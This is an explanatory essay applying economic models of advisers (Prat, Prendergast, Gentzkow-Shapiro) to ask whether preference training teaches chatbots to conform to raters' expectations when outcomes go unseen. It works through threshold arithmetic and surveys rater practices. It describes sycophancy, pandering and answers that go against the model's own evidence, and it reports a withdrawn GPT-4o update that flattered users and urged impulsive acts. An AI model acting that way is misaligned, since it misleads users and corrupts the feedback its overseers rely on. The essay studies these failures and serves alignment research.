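# Does rating AI answers without seeing their consequences train models to conform?

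## What preference training is and what its evaluators see

Preference training is the stage in building a chatbot where people or automated graders judge the model's answers and the developer tunes the model towards the answers they prefer. They usually judge the answers before anyone knows how the advice turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a graduate student called Alice who asks ChatGPT for affordable places to visit over the summer. When the conversation ends, a pop-up asks her how useful, accurate and trustworthy it was. She compares booking sites and pays for a trip only afterwards. If she rated the answer highly, then found when booking a week later that hotels in the cheapest city on the list triple their prices in July, her rating would still count in the answer's favour.

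Gebreegziabher and colleagues invented Alice to show how a researcher could ask again after the booking. In ordinary preference training, no one asks again. A rater (a paid labeller, a user or an automated grader) scores or compares answers for training, and rewards advice that looks good at the time. The worry is that a model trained on these rewards learns to give the answer people expect, even when its own information supports a different one.

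### The training stages

Developers begin with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text well but is bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book (Lambert, 2026), gives the example of a model at this stage that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

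Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on the same prediction task using instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to answer. Human writers used to supply those responses, but stronger language models now generate most of them, according to Lambert.

Preference training comes next. It uses comparisons because nobody can write a formula for an engaging story or a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two drafts they like better. OpenAI published the standard recipe in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters compared answers, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert reports 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for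 the reinforcement learning. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the compared pairs.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. A program compares the final number in a maths solution with a stored answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and the reward depends on whether the answer passes. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but this method only works for tasks whose answers a program can check.

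Real pipelines don't always follow this order. The Allen Institute for AI followed it for its open model Tülu 3, but the Chinese company DeepSeek first ran a large round of checked reinforcement learning on its R1 model and added preference rewards at the end, mixed with more checked problems. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialists and then merge them into one model. Developers of the leading commercial systems keep the details secret, though OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an outline. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It doesn't disclose how it weights these signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from people's approval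 and how much from checks.

### How comparisons become scores

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest open collections, built at the chip company NVIDIA, with 40,476 comparisons and three to five raters on each. Raters use a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justify their choice in a sentence or two. They can also reject both answers. Most developers discard the strength of the preference and train only on which answer won.

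To turn wins into scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It assumes that every answer has some positive strength *p*, and that A beats B with probability *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B). Write each strength as e^*r*, where *r* is the answer's score, divide top and bottom by A's strength, and only the gap between the two scores remains:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = *r*_A − *r*_B

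At d = 0, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, two points 88% and three points 95%. The formula can also be used to estimate the difference in scores from ratings. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, then A's score should be about one point higher than B's. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

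To build a reward model, the developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number, the score. For each compared pair, training penalises the reward model by −log of the probability it gave to the answer the rater preferred. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scored that answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below, which leads to a larger correction. After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read, which is why tens of thousands of comparisons can steer a system that answers millions of people.

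This calculation includes no measure of truth. As Lambert points out, the winning answer often isn't correct in any absolute sense; raters only have to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be wrong. If they prefer a confident but outdated list of cheap cities to a hesitant, accurate one in 73 comparisons out of 100, the outdated list gets the higher score. Accuracy affects the score only through the raters' choices, so what they know when they choose matters a good deal.

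### What each evaluator knows

| Evaluator | The answer | The user's identity and views | The truth | The later result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labeller | Full text, usually beside a rival answer | Only what the conversation reveals | Own knowledge, often with web search | No | Minutes, where reports exist; seldom published |
| Domain expert | Same as the labeller | Same as the labeller | Professional knowledge, often with web search | No | Seldom published |
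| User pressing thumbs up or down | The answer as received, normally alone | Complete | Whatever the user knows or looks up | Usually not yet | No limit, but usually at once |
| Language-model judge | Full text, often with a rival answer and written criteria | Whatever the developer includes in the prompt | Learned knowledge, sometimes a reference answer | No | Computing time only |
| Automatic checker | The testable part, such as a final number or a program | Normally nothing | A stored answer or a test | Only the result of the test itself | Computing time only |

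The labeller's row rests mainly on the guidelines published by Wang and colleagues, which are unusually detailed. Labellers read the conversation so far and two candidate replies to the last message. They know nothing about the user beyond what the user typed, and must skip any task containing a real person's address, phone number or similar details. They may verify claims with a search engine but may not consult a chatbot. They grade correctness separately from clarity and overall helpfulness, and can tick a box to flag a reply that should have challenged a false premise in the question. Labellers following these rules therefore do more than record a first impression, and they have an explicit reason to mark down a reply that goes along with a user's mistake.

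The same rules exclude many of the questions where consequences matter most. Raters must skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and the guidelines give "Which stock should I invest in?" as an example. If the raters complied, the collection contains no human ratings of such advice, and a model tuned on it has to answer these requests using what it learned from safer subjects.

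Wang and colleagues also clean the ratings. For each comparison, they keep the three ratings that agree most with one another, and they drop the comparison if even those three differ widely. The remaining ratings agree very closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect), which they credit partly to the cleaning. Discarding an outlying rating makes sense if the rater was careless, but that rater may instead have been the only one to spot an error, and the procedure can't distinguish the two cases.

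Information about how much time raters get comes mostly from workers and leaked documents, and mostly concerns Google. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper report in which a rater's time to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. Conditions for Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, seem to have been worse. OSNews quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found deadlines as short as three minutes. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites instructions to judge from current knowledge or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check, and one of the training examples for raters concerned dosages of a blood pressure drug. Bard has since been replaced, and these accounts can't establish what is typical across the industry.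 It also isn't certain that the ratings were used to train models. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes Google's reply that its quality raters help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

Domain experts are better able to tell whether an answer is true, provided that the developer sends them questions in their field. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science tasks and software engineering experience for code. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google stopped letting contractors skip prompts outside their expertise in late 2024, which earlier guidelines had allowed. Even experts working in their own field don't see what happens when someone acts on an answer. A doctor who grades treatment advice, for example, doesn't find out how the patient fared.

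Unlike other evaluators, users know exactly who is asking and what that person hopes to hear. But they seldom give feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any, much of it as terse as "wrong". In the paper's interviews with 16 regular users, difficulty in verifying an answer was one of four barriers to giving good feedback. User feedback still reaches training. OpenAI says that it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, began withdrawing the update three days after release, and concluded that such feedback can favour more agreeable responses. According to Lambert, it is also unsettled whether paid raters should judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves, since a separate judge might be less open to flattery.

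Many developers now use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the judge receives the prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Newer set-ups give the judge a rubric, a checklist that another model has written for that particular prompt, sometimes with an ideal answer to refer to. Such a judge can be more accurate than a hurried labeller, but it also has systematic biases, such as a preference for its own writing. Lambert describes human data as noisy with little bias, and machine data as biased with little noise. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well a grader picks the better answer, which they consider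 well behind the best reward models trained on human ratings.

Of the evaluators, only the automatic checker can reliably establish what is true, and its scope is narrow. If a user asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can confirm that each sentence does, but it can't judge the poem's quality. A maths checker that looks only at the final number passes a solution that reached it by a faulty argument. No program could have checked Alice's list of cities for whether she would be glad she went.

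How developers combine these evaluators is largely secret. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process: as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its complete human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and machine ratings in the latest systems. The table therefore describes documented practice, which may differ from what the largest laboratories do today.

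### Two kinds of transparency

The economist Andrea Prat distinguishes action transparency, where the evaluator sees what the adviser did or said, from consequence transparency, where the evaluator sees how the action or advice turned out. Prat's model shows that an adviser judged only on visible actions can do best by ignoring what it knows. Alice's pop-up gives her only action transparency, so her first rating is less informed than one made after seeing how the advice turned out. An investor who looks at the year-end balance but never at the trades has only consequence transparency.

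A labeller can know that an answer is accurate without knowing its consequences. With a search engine, they may confirm that the hotel prices in an answer were correct that day, but still not learn whether the user enjoyed the trip or could afford it. For some tasks, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, checking the answer and learning its consequences are nearly the same.

Most evaluation falls between seeing every result and seeing none. The outcome-observation rate, ρ, is the share of cases in which the evaluator learns the result before scoring. If raters learned what happened in 5 cases out of 100, ρ would be 0.05. For ordinary labelling of advice, ρ must be close to zero, because often no user has acted on either of the two answers being compared.

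Two obvious ways to raise it are outcome-based feedback and delayed evaluation. Outcome-based feedback computes the reward from what happened, such as a passed test or a forecast that came true, rather than from anyone's impression of the answer. Delayed evaluation still asks a person for a rating, but only after the user has had time to act, as with Alice's second prompt. A changed rating doesn't by itself prove that someone learned from experience, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days, with the same queries and answers but their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. A study of delayed ratings has to find more change than this before it can attribute the change to consequences.

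### Conformity, pandering, tailoring and sycophancy

People use these four words loosely, and for the argument they need to stay apart.

Conformity means giving the answer evaluators expect despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a model might retrieve documents showing that a famously cheap city has become expensive, but still include it on a budget list because raters expect to see it there. The model is following a general expectation rather than any individual's opinion.

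An adviser panders when it conforms to what it knows or guesses its audience believes, to win their approval. For example, Alice mentions that she has always heard Lisbon is a bargain. The model has good evidence that it isn't this year, but recommends Lisbon anyway because she will like the reply.

A model tailors its answers when it answers the same question differently depending on who the user seems to be or what they seem to believe. For example, if asked whether budget airlines are safe, it might reassure someone who writes like a seasoned traveller and alarm someone who writes like a nervous one. A rater who reads one conversation at a time can't catch this, since each reply may look reasonable on its own. Tailoring becomes a problem when the facts the model presents change with the user, but some variation is good service. A wheelchair user and a mountaineer should get different itineraries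 because they need different things.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Suppose Alice shows a model her plan to see six cities in four days, and the model calls it inspired. OpenAI found more serious cases in the GPT-4o update it withdrew, which validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

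Readers can often recognise sycophancy from the answer alone. Conformity and pandering also imply that the model had better information and gave something else. To show this, an experimenter needs an independent measure of that information, such as the same model's answer when it hasn't been shown anyone's opinion. A model that praises a bad plan because it can't tell good plans from bad is sycophantic but isn't pandering. Letting evaluators see the consequences might correct this too, but it would do so by teaching the model which plans fail.

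The first question is how far preference training recreates the conditions under which an adviser gains by saying what its evaluators expect. The second is whether rewarding outcomes, collecting ratings later or publishing the answers would change what the model learns to say.

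## Why an adviser judged on visible actions ignores what it knows

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) presents a small mathematical model in which an investor, employer or voter can do worse by seeing more of what an adviser does, contrary to what many economists hold. In the model, an adviser who knows that the evaluator will see their choice can gain by conforming. The evaluator then gets worse advice and learns nothing about whether the adviser is any good.

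Prat (2004), in a draft of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, illustrates the problem using the example of a fund manager who has to put an investor's money into either blue chips (shares of large, established companies) or smaller technology firms.

### The model

The world is in one of two states, 0 or 1. In the fund example, technology shares do better than blue chips in state 1 and worse in state 0. The adviser is either able or poor. Neither the adviser nor the evaluator knows which, though both know the odds.

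The adviser receives a private signal, also 0 or 1, about the state. An able adviser's signal is right more often than a poor one's. Across both kinds of adviser, following the signal gives the best chance of being right. The adviser then takes an action, 0 or 1. The result is good if the action matches the state and bad if it doesn't. In this model, an honest adviser is one whose action matches its signal.

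Finally, the evaluator uses Bayes's rule and whatever she can see to revise the probability that the adviser is able. That probability is the adviser's reputation and whole payoff. The manager has no stake in the fund and no preference for either sort of share, and only wants to look able. This assumption simplifies a longer story in which the investor later decides whether to keep the manager or hire someone else. The investor wants a good result now, but she also wants to learn how able the manager is to help her make that later decision.

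### The smart signal

If the evaluator could see the adviser's signal directly, one of the two possible signals would reflect better on the adviser than the other, because an able adviser is more likely to receive it than a poor one. Prat calls this the smart signal. In the fund example, it is the signal that favours technology, because small technology firms are hard to assess and skill matters more in recognising a good year for them.

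In an early draft of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2002) offers another reading, in which state 0 is business as usual and state 1 is a structural change that only able people can spot. An adviser who sees nothing unusual may well be right, but acting on that signal makes them look as if they missed something. A conforming adviser therefore announces a change every time, whether or not they see any sign of one, so conformity isn't the same as caution.

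### An example in which honesty breaks down

In Prat's example, half of all advisers are able and the two states are equally likely. In state 1, an able adviser always receives signal 1. In state 0, it receives either signal with equal probability, as a poor adviser does in both states.

An able adviser therefore gets signal 1 in three cases out of four, and a poor adviser gets it in two out of four. If the evaluator could see the signal, a 1 would raise her estimate that the adviser is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a 0 would lower it to 1/3. But signal 1, which suggests ability, is less reliable than signal 0, because it is right three times in five and signal 0 is right two times in three.

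Suppose the investor sees only whether the fund did well. Able managers who follow their signals succeed 3/4 of the time and poor ones 1/2 of the time, for an average of 5/8. A success raises a manager's reputation to 3/5 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (The paper prints 2/5 for a failure, but this must be a slip, because the two reputations, weighted by how often they occur, have to average 1/2. The argument doesn't depend on this figure.) A manager with signal 0 expects a reputation of 0.51 from following it and 0.42 from going against it, so a manager who wants to look able follows the signal honestly.

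Now let the investor see the portfolio as well. If she believes that managers follow their signals, she will assign these reputations:

| | State was 1 | State was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager played 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager played 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

An able manager never receives signal 0 in state 1, so a manager who plays 0 in that state must be poor. In state 0 everyone guesses, so the choice carries no information about ability. Playing 1 is therefore never worse for a manager's reputation than playing 0, and is sometimes much better.

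A manager with signal 0 thinks that the state is 0 with probability 2/3. The expected reputations are:

- from playing 1: 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9
- from playing 0: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

So the manager buys technology shares while believing that blue chips are twice as likely to do better.

The investor can work this out too. Once every manager plays 1 regardless of the signal, the choice no longer distinguishes able managers from poor ones, and everyone's reputation stays at 1/2. The fund succeeds half the time, as it would if the manager tossed a coin. The investor doesn't expect anyone to play 0 and may think worse of a manager who does. As long as she doesn't think better of that manager, nobody gains by switching. Everyone playing 0 can persist for the same reason, and in this example the fund does just as badly.

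The investor in the example saw the results in both cases. Letting her also see the portfolio cut the success rate from 5/8 to 1/2.

She also had no view about which shares would do better, since she thought the two states equally likely. The managers conformed to her idea of how an able manager behaves. In Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", by contrast, the adviser guesses at the evaluator's opinion and repeats it.

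### When visible actions do harm

The example is extreme because an able adviser has no advantage at all in state 0. Proposition 2 in Prat's paper gives the general condition for honesty when the evaluator always sees both the action and the result. With equally likely states, and 1 as the smart signal, it is:

(chance of signal 1 in state 0) / (chance of signal 1 in state 1) ≤ (able adviser's edge in state 0) / (able adviser's edge in state 1)

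The probabilities on the left side are for an adviser picked at random. The edge is how much more often an able adviser's signal is right than a poor one's. In the example, the left side is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The right side is 0 because the able adviser has no edge in state 0, so the condition fails.

If the condition holds, honest advice is an equilibrium, meaning that the adviser can't gain by departing from it, given what the evaluator believes, and the evaluator's beliefs are correct, given what the adviser does. If the condition fails, there is no equilibrium in which the action carries any information about the signal, which rules out honesty even some of the time.

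By Proposition 3, the evaluator should want to see the adviser's action if and only if the condition holds. When it holds, the adviser behaves the same way whether or not she sees the action, and seeing it helps her judge ability. For example, a correct purchase of technology shares reveals more about a manager's ability than a correct purchase of blue chips. When the condition fails, she loses both the good advice and the information about ability if she sees the action.

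Her promise not to look is hard to keep. The more one signal reveals about ability, the more she would learn by looking at an honest adviser's action afterwards. But in those same cases, the adviser will be honest only if it is sure she won't look.

### How often the evaluator must see results

So far the evaluator has always learned the result, but in Proposition 4 Prat lets her see the result with one probability and the action with another. For any given chance of seeing the result, there is a limit to how often she can see the action before the adviser stops being honest. That limit stays the same or rises as she becomes more likely to see the result.

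Only the fear of failure discourages conformity. An adviser who pretends to have received the smart signal is probably taking the wrong action. This pretence works if nobody sees the result, but if the evaluator sees it, the adviser will probably have a failure on its record.

In the fund example, the proposition's formula implies that if the investor always sees the result, managers stay honest as long as she sees the portfolio no more than 2/7 of the time. If she sees only half of the results, the limit drops to 2/13. If she never sees results, the limit is zero, so even a small chance that she'll see the portfolio makes pretending worthwhile for managers.

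A rater always sees the answer, so for preference training it is more useful to fix the visibility of the action at 100% and ask how large ρ, the rate at which outcomes are observed, must be for the adviser to be honest. In the fund example, honesty fails even when ρ is 1. A less lopsided case is more informative. In this case, the able adviser errs in state 0 only 10% of the time, instead of 50%, and everything else stays the same. Prat doesn't work through this case, but the numbers follow from his formulas.

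Signal 1 is still the smart signal, but only barely, because an able adviser receives it 55% of the time and a poor one 50%. If the evaluator never sees results, an adviser who plays 1 has a reputation of 0.524 and one who plays 0 has 0.474. An adviser with signal 0 therefore gains 0.050 in reputation by playing 1.

If she does see the result, pretending lowers an adviser's reputation by 0.175 on average across both states. An adviser with signal 0 thinks the state is 0 with probability 0.74. Able advisers seldom play 1 in that state, so anyone who does falls to a reputation of 0.17, while anyone who plays 0 rises to 0.64.

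Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

ρ × 0.175 ≥ (1 − ρ) × 0.050

This gives ρ ≥ 2/9, so the evaluator needs to see at least about 22% of the results. Honest advisers in this case are right 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they all take the same action.

The smallest sufficient ρ depends heavily on the able adviser's error rate in state 0. If that rate is ε, the smallest sufficient ρ is 3ε(1 + 2ε) / (2(1 − ε)²), for ε up to 25%.

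| Able adviser's error rate in state 0 | Gain from pretending, results unseen | Loss from pretending, results seen | Smallest ρ for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.249 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.22 |
| 15% | 0.075 | 0.111 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.127 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% (Prat's example) | 0.267 | None: pretending gains 0.222 | No value is enough |

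Doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% roughly triples the share of results the evaluator has to see. If the error rate is above 25%, pretending is the better strategy even when she sees every result. The figure of 2/9 therefore applies only to one set of invented probabilities, and is not an estimate of how many chatbot answers a company would have to follow up.

A ρ above the threshold also doesn't guarantee honesty. It makes honest advice an equilibrium, but every adviser playing the same action is an equilibrium at every value of ρ. If the evaluator expects one action from everybody and thinks no better of anyone who departs from it, advisers have no reason to depart from it.

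The top of the table covers cases where one signal is only slightly smarter than the other. In these cases, visible actions do no harm if the evaluator always sees results. But if she never sees results, any positive error rate in the first column gives the adviser a reason to pretend, because the adviser loses nothing by pretending and gains something, though the gain may be tiny.

### Why more information never hurts in Holmström's model

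These results seem to contradict a well-known theorem. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) studied an employer who can't observe how hard a worker tries and must rely on imperfect evidence. He proved that an extra piece of evidence allows a contract that is better for both sides if and only if it carries some information about effort that the result alone doesn't. Even very noisy evidence of this kind has some value, provided that it costs nothing to collect.

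His example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Sometimes a part that the repairman doesn't look after fails. If the employer can find out which part failed, she can pay him more for the same running time when the failure wasn't his responsibility. She can then get the same effort from him for less money.

In this setting more information can't hurt, because the employer writes the contract before the work begins and can base pay on anything both sides will observe. She can leave out any evidence that would do more harm than good. Prat's evaluator has no such contract. The adviser's reward is the evaluator's opinion, and she can't promise that her opinion will ignore an action she has seen, so she can exclude the action only by not looking at it.

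A contract would solve the problem in the fund example. Suppose that the investor could pay a bonus for a good result. A manager with signal 0 has a 2/3 chance of success by following it and a 1/3 chance by going against it, while pretending adds 2/9 to the manager's reputation. A bonus worth at least 2/3 would make honesty pay again, even with the portfolio in full view. (Reputation runs from 0, certainly poor, to 1, certainly able, so this is a large bonus.)

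The two models also differ in what goes wrong. The worker in the 1979 paper is tempted to do less work, whereas Prat's adviser has no work to avoid, and the evaluator loses because the adviser ignores what it knows.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) points out that if valuable information arrives late, the best contract delays pay until it arrives. He says it was clearly unsound for companies in the 1990s to let executives sell their stock options so quickly, and he suspects that the waiting periods were still too short when he gave the lecture.

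### Limits of the model

The adviser in Prat's model doesn't know its own ability. An adviser that did could take an unexpected action to show how confident it was, since only an adviser sure of its signal would take that risk. Prat reports that this weakens the incentive to conform, but that the main results still hold.

The assumption that pay can't depend on results is realistic for some jobs. Voters can't offer a politician a bonus if a reform works. Prat also cites a 1940 US law that bars extra payments to mutual fund managers for good returns. Where results do affect pay, the adviser has a second reason to be right, and the thresholds above no longer apply.

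The adviser's payoff rises linearly with its reputation. This assumption is common in such models and simplifies the mathematics, but Prat warns that it can affect the results. An adviser who keeps the job only if its reputation passes some cut-off might behave differently.

Hiding the action also carries a risk that the model leaves out, because the model's adviser has no preference between the two actions and no way to cheat. Real fund managers can enrich themselves at their investors' expense, and Prat accepts that the risk of conformity has to be weighed against the risk of abuses such as late trading. Hiding the action may also be impossible. If the manager has only two portfolios to choose from, an investor who knows the fund's return and the market prices can deduce which one the manager held. The argument for secrecy therefore needs a setting in which the action is harder to deduce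 from the results.

Seeing the results of advice, by contrast, only helps in this model. In other models it can also do harm, for example by making a respected adviser avoid risky advice that might visibly fail.

### Evidence from people and institutions

Prat finds some support in a comparison of US funds by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. In their data, pension funds' share investments did worse than mutual funds. This is surprising, because pension funds are watched by professionals with a lot of money at stake, while mutual funds have many small investors who presumably watch less closely. But the professionals hear the managers explain their strategies, whereas mutual fund investors mostly go by the yearly return. Pension managers may therefore choose portfolios that are easy to defend in a meeting. The comparison fits the model but doesn't test it, since the two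 kinds of fund differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

Freedom of information laws fit Proposition 4. At the time of the paper, more than thirty countries had open government codes, and all of them allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden gave citizens no right to information about a decision until the government had carried it out, which is roughly when people can begin to judge its effects. There are other explanations for this secrecy, such as protecting a negotiating position.

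*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) gives more direct evidence, from a laboratory experiment on committees whose members care about seeming competent. Each member has private information, more accurate for some than for others, and the members discuss a decision and then vote. The experiment compared three levels of transparency. As the theory largely predicted, transparency made the committees worse at pooling what their members knew, both in the discussion and in the vote. This shows that people hold back useful information to protect a reputation. The experiment doesn't test the thresholds for ρ, which concern a single adviser whose evaluator sees only some of the results.

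## Which conditions of the adviser model hold in preference training

The adviser in Prat's model works under five conditions. The evaluator sees the adviser's action, may not see its result, and can't see the private information behind it. The adviser cares only about its reputation, and no contract can pay it for good results. The first three conditions describe preference training fairly well. The last two don't, so the thresholds from the fund example don't directly apply to a chatbot. Two other economic models, one of yes-men and one of newspapers, are closer to preference training.

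### Prat's five conditions

The visible action condition holds completely, because a rater has to read an answer to score it. For the same reason, raters can't use the remedy that works for the fund, where the investor agrees to look only at the yearly return.

The rater usually can't see the result either. Prat's example of a late result is a health system reform, where the public can read the provisions immediately but the effects take years to develop. Raters likewise see most chatbot advice before its effects appear, with code the main exception.

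The private-information condition holds less clearly. Prat's adviser has a signal worth following, and a language model often does too, because it was trained on far more text than any rater has read and may have retrieved a document she hasn't seen. But sometimes the rater has better information than the model. Training the model to match her then makes it more accurate, which is part of the reason for collecting her ratings. Conformity reduces accuracy only when the model has information that ought to overturn the expected answer.

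The comparison fails on reputation. The rater scores a single answer, and the model has no career for that score to affect. The model also doesn't need to want the rater's approval to conform. If agreeable answers score higher, reinforcement learning makes the model write more of them, whether or not it internally represents a rater or her opinion.

But this selection works only if the model's answers vary. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that they vary very little when the model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user thinks. Prat's adviser doesn't need this variation, because it could decide to conform on any question, including one where it had never conformed before.

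The last condition, that nobody can contract on results, fails because the developer writes the reward rule. The developer can reward a passed test, subtract points for flattery, or leave out a whole category of ratings. Holmström's employer can also set rewards this way, but Prat's investor can't. So the paradox that an evaluator can gain by seeing less need not apply to chatbots. A developer who has recorded both the answer and the result can reward the result and ignore the rest.

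For most advice, however, the developer has no recorded result to put into the rule, so it uses ratings instead, and a reward learned from ratings has the raters' leanings. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with tasks that can be checked. If a program that tests code gives high marks to wrong answers, someone has specified it badly, but a learned reward that favours agreement may accurately reflect what raters preferred. The problem with preference training is therefore that raters have too little to go on besides the answers, not that they see them.

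### Two closer models

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) studies workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective judgement. The economist Robin Hanson gives a plain version of the model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss wants to know a number, such as the best setting for a design. She has a rough estimate, and a worker can produce a better one with effort. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only judge his work by comparing his estimate with hers, so she pays him more the closer the two are.

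Rewarding the adviser for matching her estimate works while he has no idea what it is. Her estimate is the truth plus an error he can't predict, so his best guess at her number is also his best guess at the right one. This stops working once he learns something about her estimate. Suppose his evidence points to 140 and he finds out that she favours 100. Her opinion might justify moving his estimate to 135, but he is rewarded most for reporting 100.

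The boss in this model can restore honesty by paying a flat wage. According to Prat's summary, the worker then reports truthfully and makes the minimum effort. Prendergast concludes that firms may sensibly give up incentive pay for this reason. A developer could do the equivalent by leaving a question out of preference training, which would remove the pressure to agree, but the model would also miss whatever the ratings would have taught it about being useful.

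A rater is more like this boss than like Prat's investor. She scores an answer partly by comparing it with what she already thinks, and the model gets clues to her view from the prompt and from thousands of earlier ratings. The main difference is that the boss uses her opinion to make a worker try hard, which a developer doesn't have to do with a model.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) is closer still to preference training, because nobody in its model has to be paid to make an effort. Audiences can't observe a news outlet's quality directly, so they judge it by how well its reports fit their prior beliefs. An outlet that wants to seem reliable therefore slants its reports towards what its audience already thinks. Outlets slant less when the truth comes out later.

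Readers can trust an outlet more for agreeing with them without being vain or closed-minded. Suppose half of all outlets are always right, the other half are right 60% of the time, and a reader is 70% sure of some claim. If an outlet confirms the claim and she updates by Bayes's rule, her probability that the outlet is always right rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If the outlet denies the claim, the probability falls to 0.39. Her reasoning is correct, because a report that sounds false is more likely to come from an outlet that gets things wrong.

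The same effect occurs in Prat's model, though it doesn't show up in the fund example because the two states there are equally likely. If one state is more likely and ability helps equally in both, then under his formula the signal for the more likely state is the smart one, so the adviser looks able by saying what the evaluator already expected.

### A rater who is 70% sure

The same arithmetic applies when a rater grades an answer instead of an outlet. Let X be the claim that Lisbon is still a cheap place to visit. A rater believes X with probability 0.7, and she thinks the model is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. She wants to reward accuracy, so she scores each answer by her estimate of the chance that it is right:

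- score for "X": (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90
- score for "not X": (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

"X" scores higher even when the model's evidence is against X, so training on these scores teaches the model to say "X" every time. Suppose the rater correctly estimates that claims like X are true 70% of the time and that the model's evidence is right 80% of the time. A model that followed its evidence would be right in 80 cases out of 100, while one that always says "X" would be right in 70. If the rater is overconfident and such claims are true only half the time, the model that always says "X" would be right in only 50.

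Now suppose that the rater sometimes learns the truth first, and then gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a model whose evidence points to "not X". Given how often such claims are true, its evidence makes "not X" 63% likely and leaves "X" at 37%. When the rater learns the truth, switching to "X" lowers the expected score by 0.26. When she doesn't, switching raises the score by 0.27. Following the evidence pays if

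ρ × 0.26 ≥ (1 − ρ) × 0.27

which gives ρ of at least about 0.51. She would have to learn the truth in more than half of all cases. The newspaper's threshold is also 0.51, since its average accuracy is 80% too, and its reputation rises in a straight line with the reader's estimate that the report is right. This is why the model's lack of a career matters so little. Grading an answer by how likely it seems to be right creates the same pressure as grading the author.

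The threshold depends a great deal on how accurate the model is, assuming that the rater knows:

| Model's accuracy | Score for "X" | Score for "not X" | Accuracy lost by always saying "X" | Smallest ρ for following the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.56 | 5 points | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 10 points | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 20 points | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 25 points | 0.10 |
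| 99% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 29 points | 0.02 |

A rater hardly penalises a very good model for contradicting her if she knows how good it is. If the model is right 95% of the time but she still thinks it is right 80% of the time, the smallest sufficient ρ is 0.26, compared with 0.10 if she knew the true rate. A model that improves faster than its raters' opinion of it therefore stays under more pressure to conform than the table suggests.

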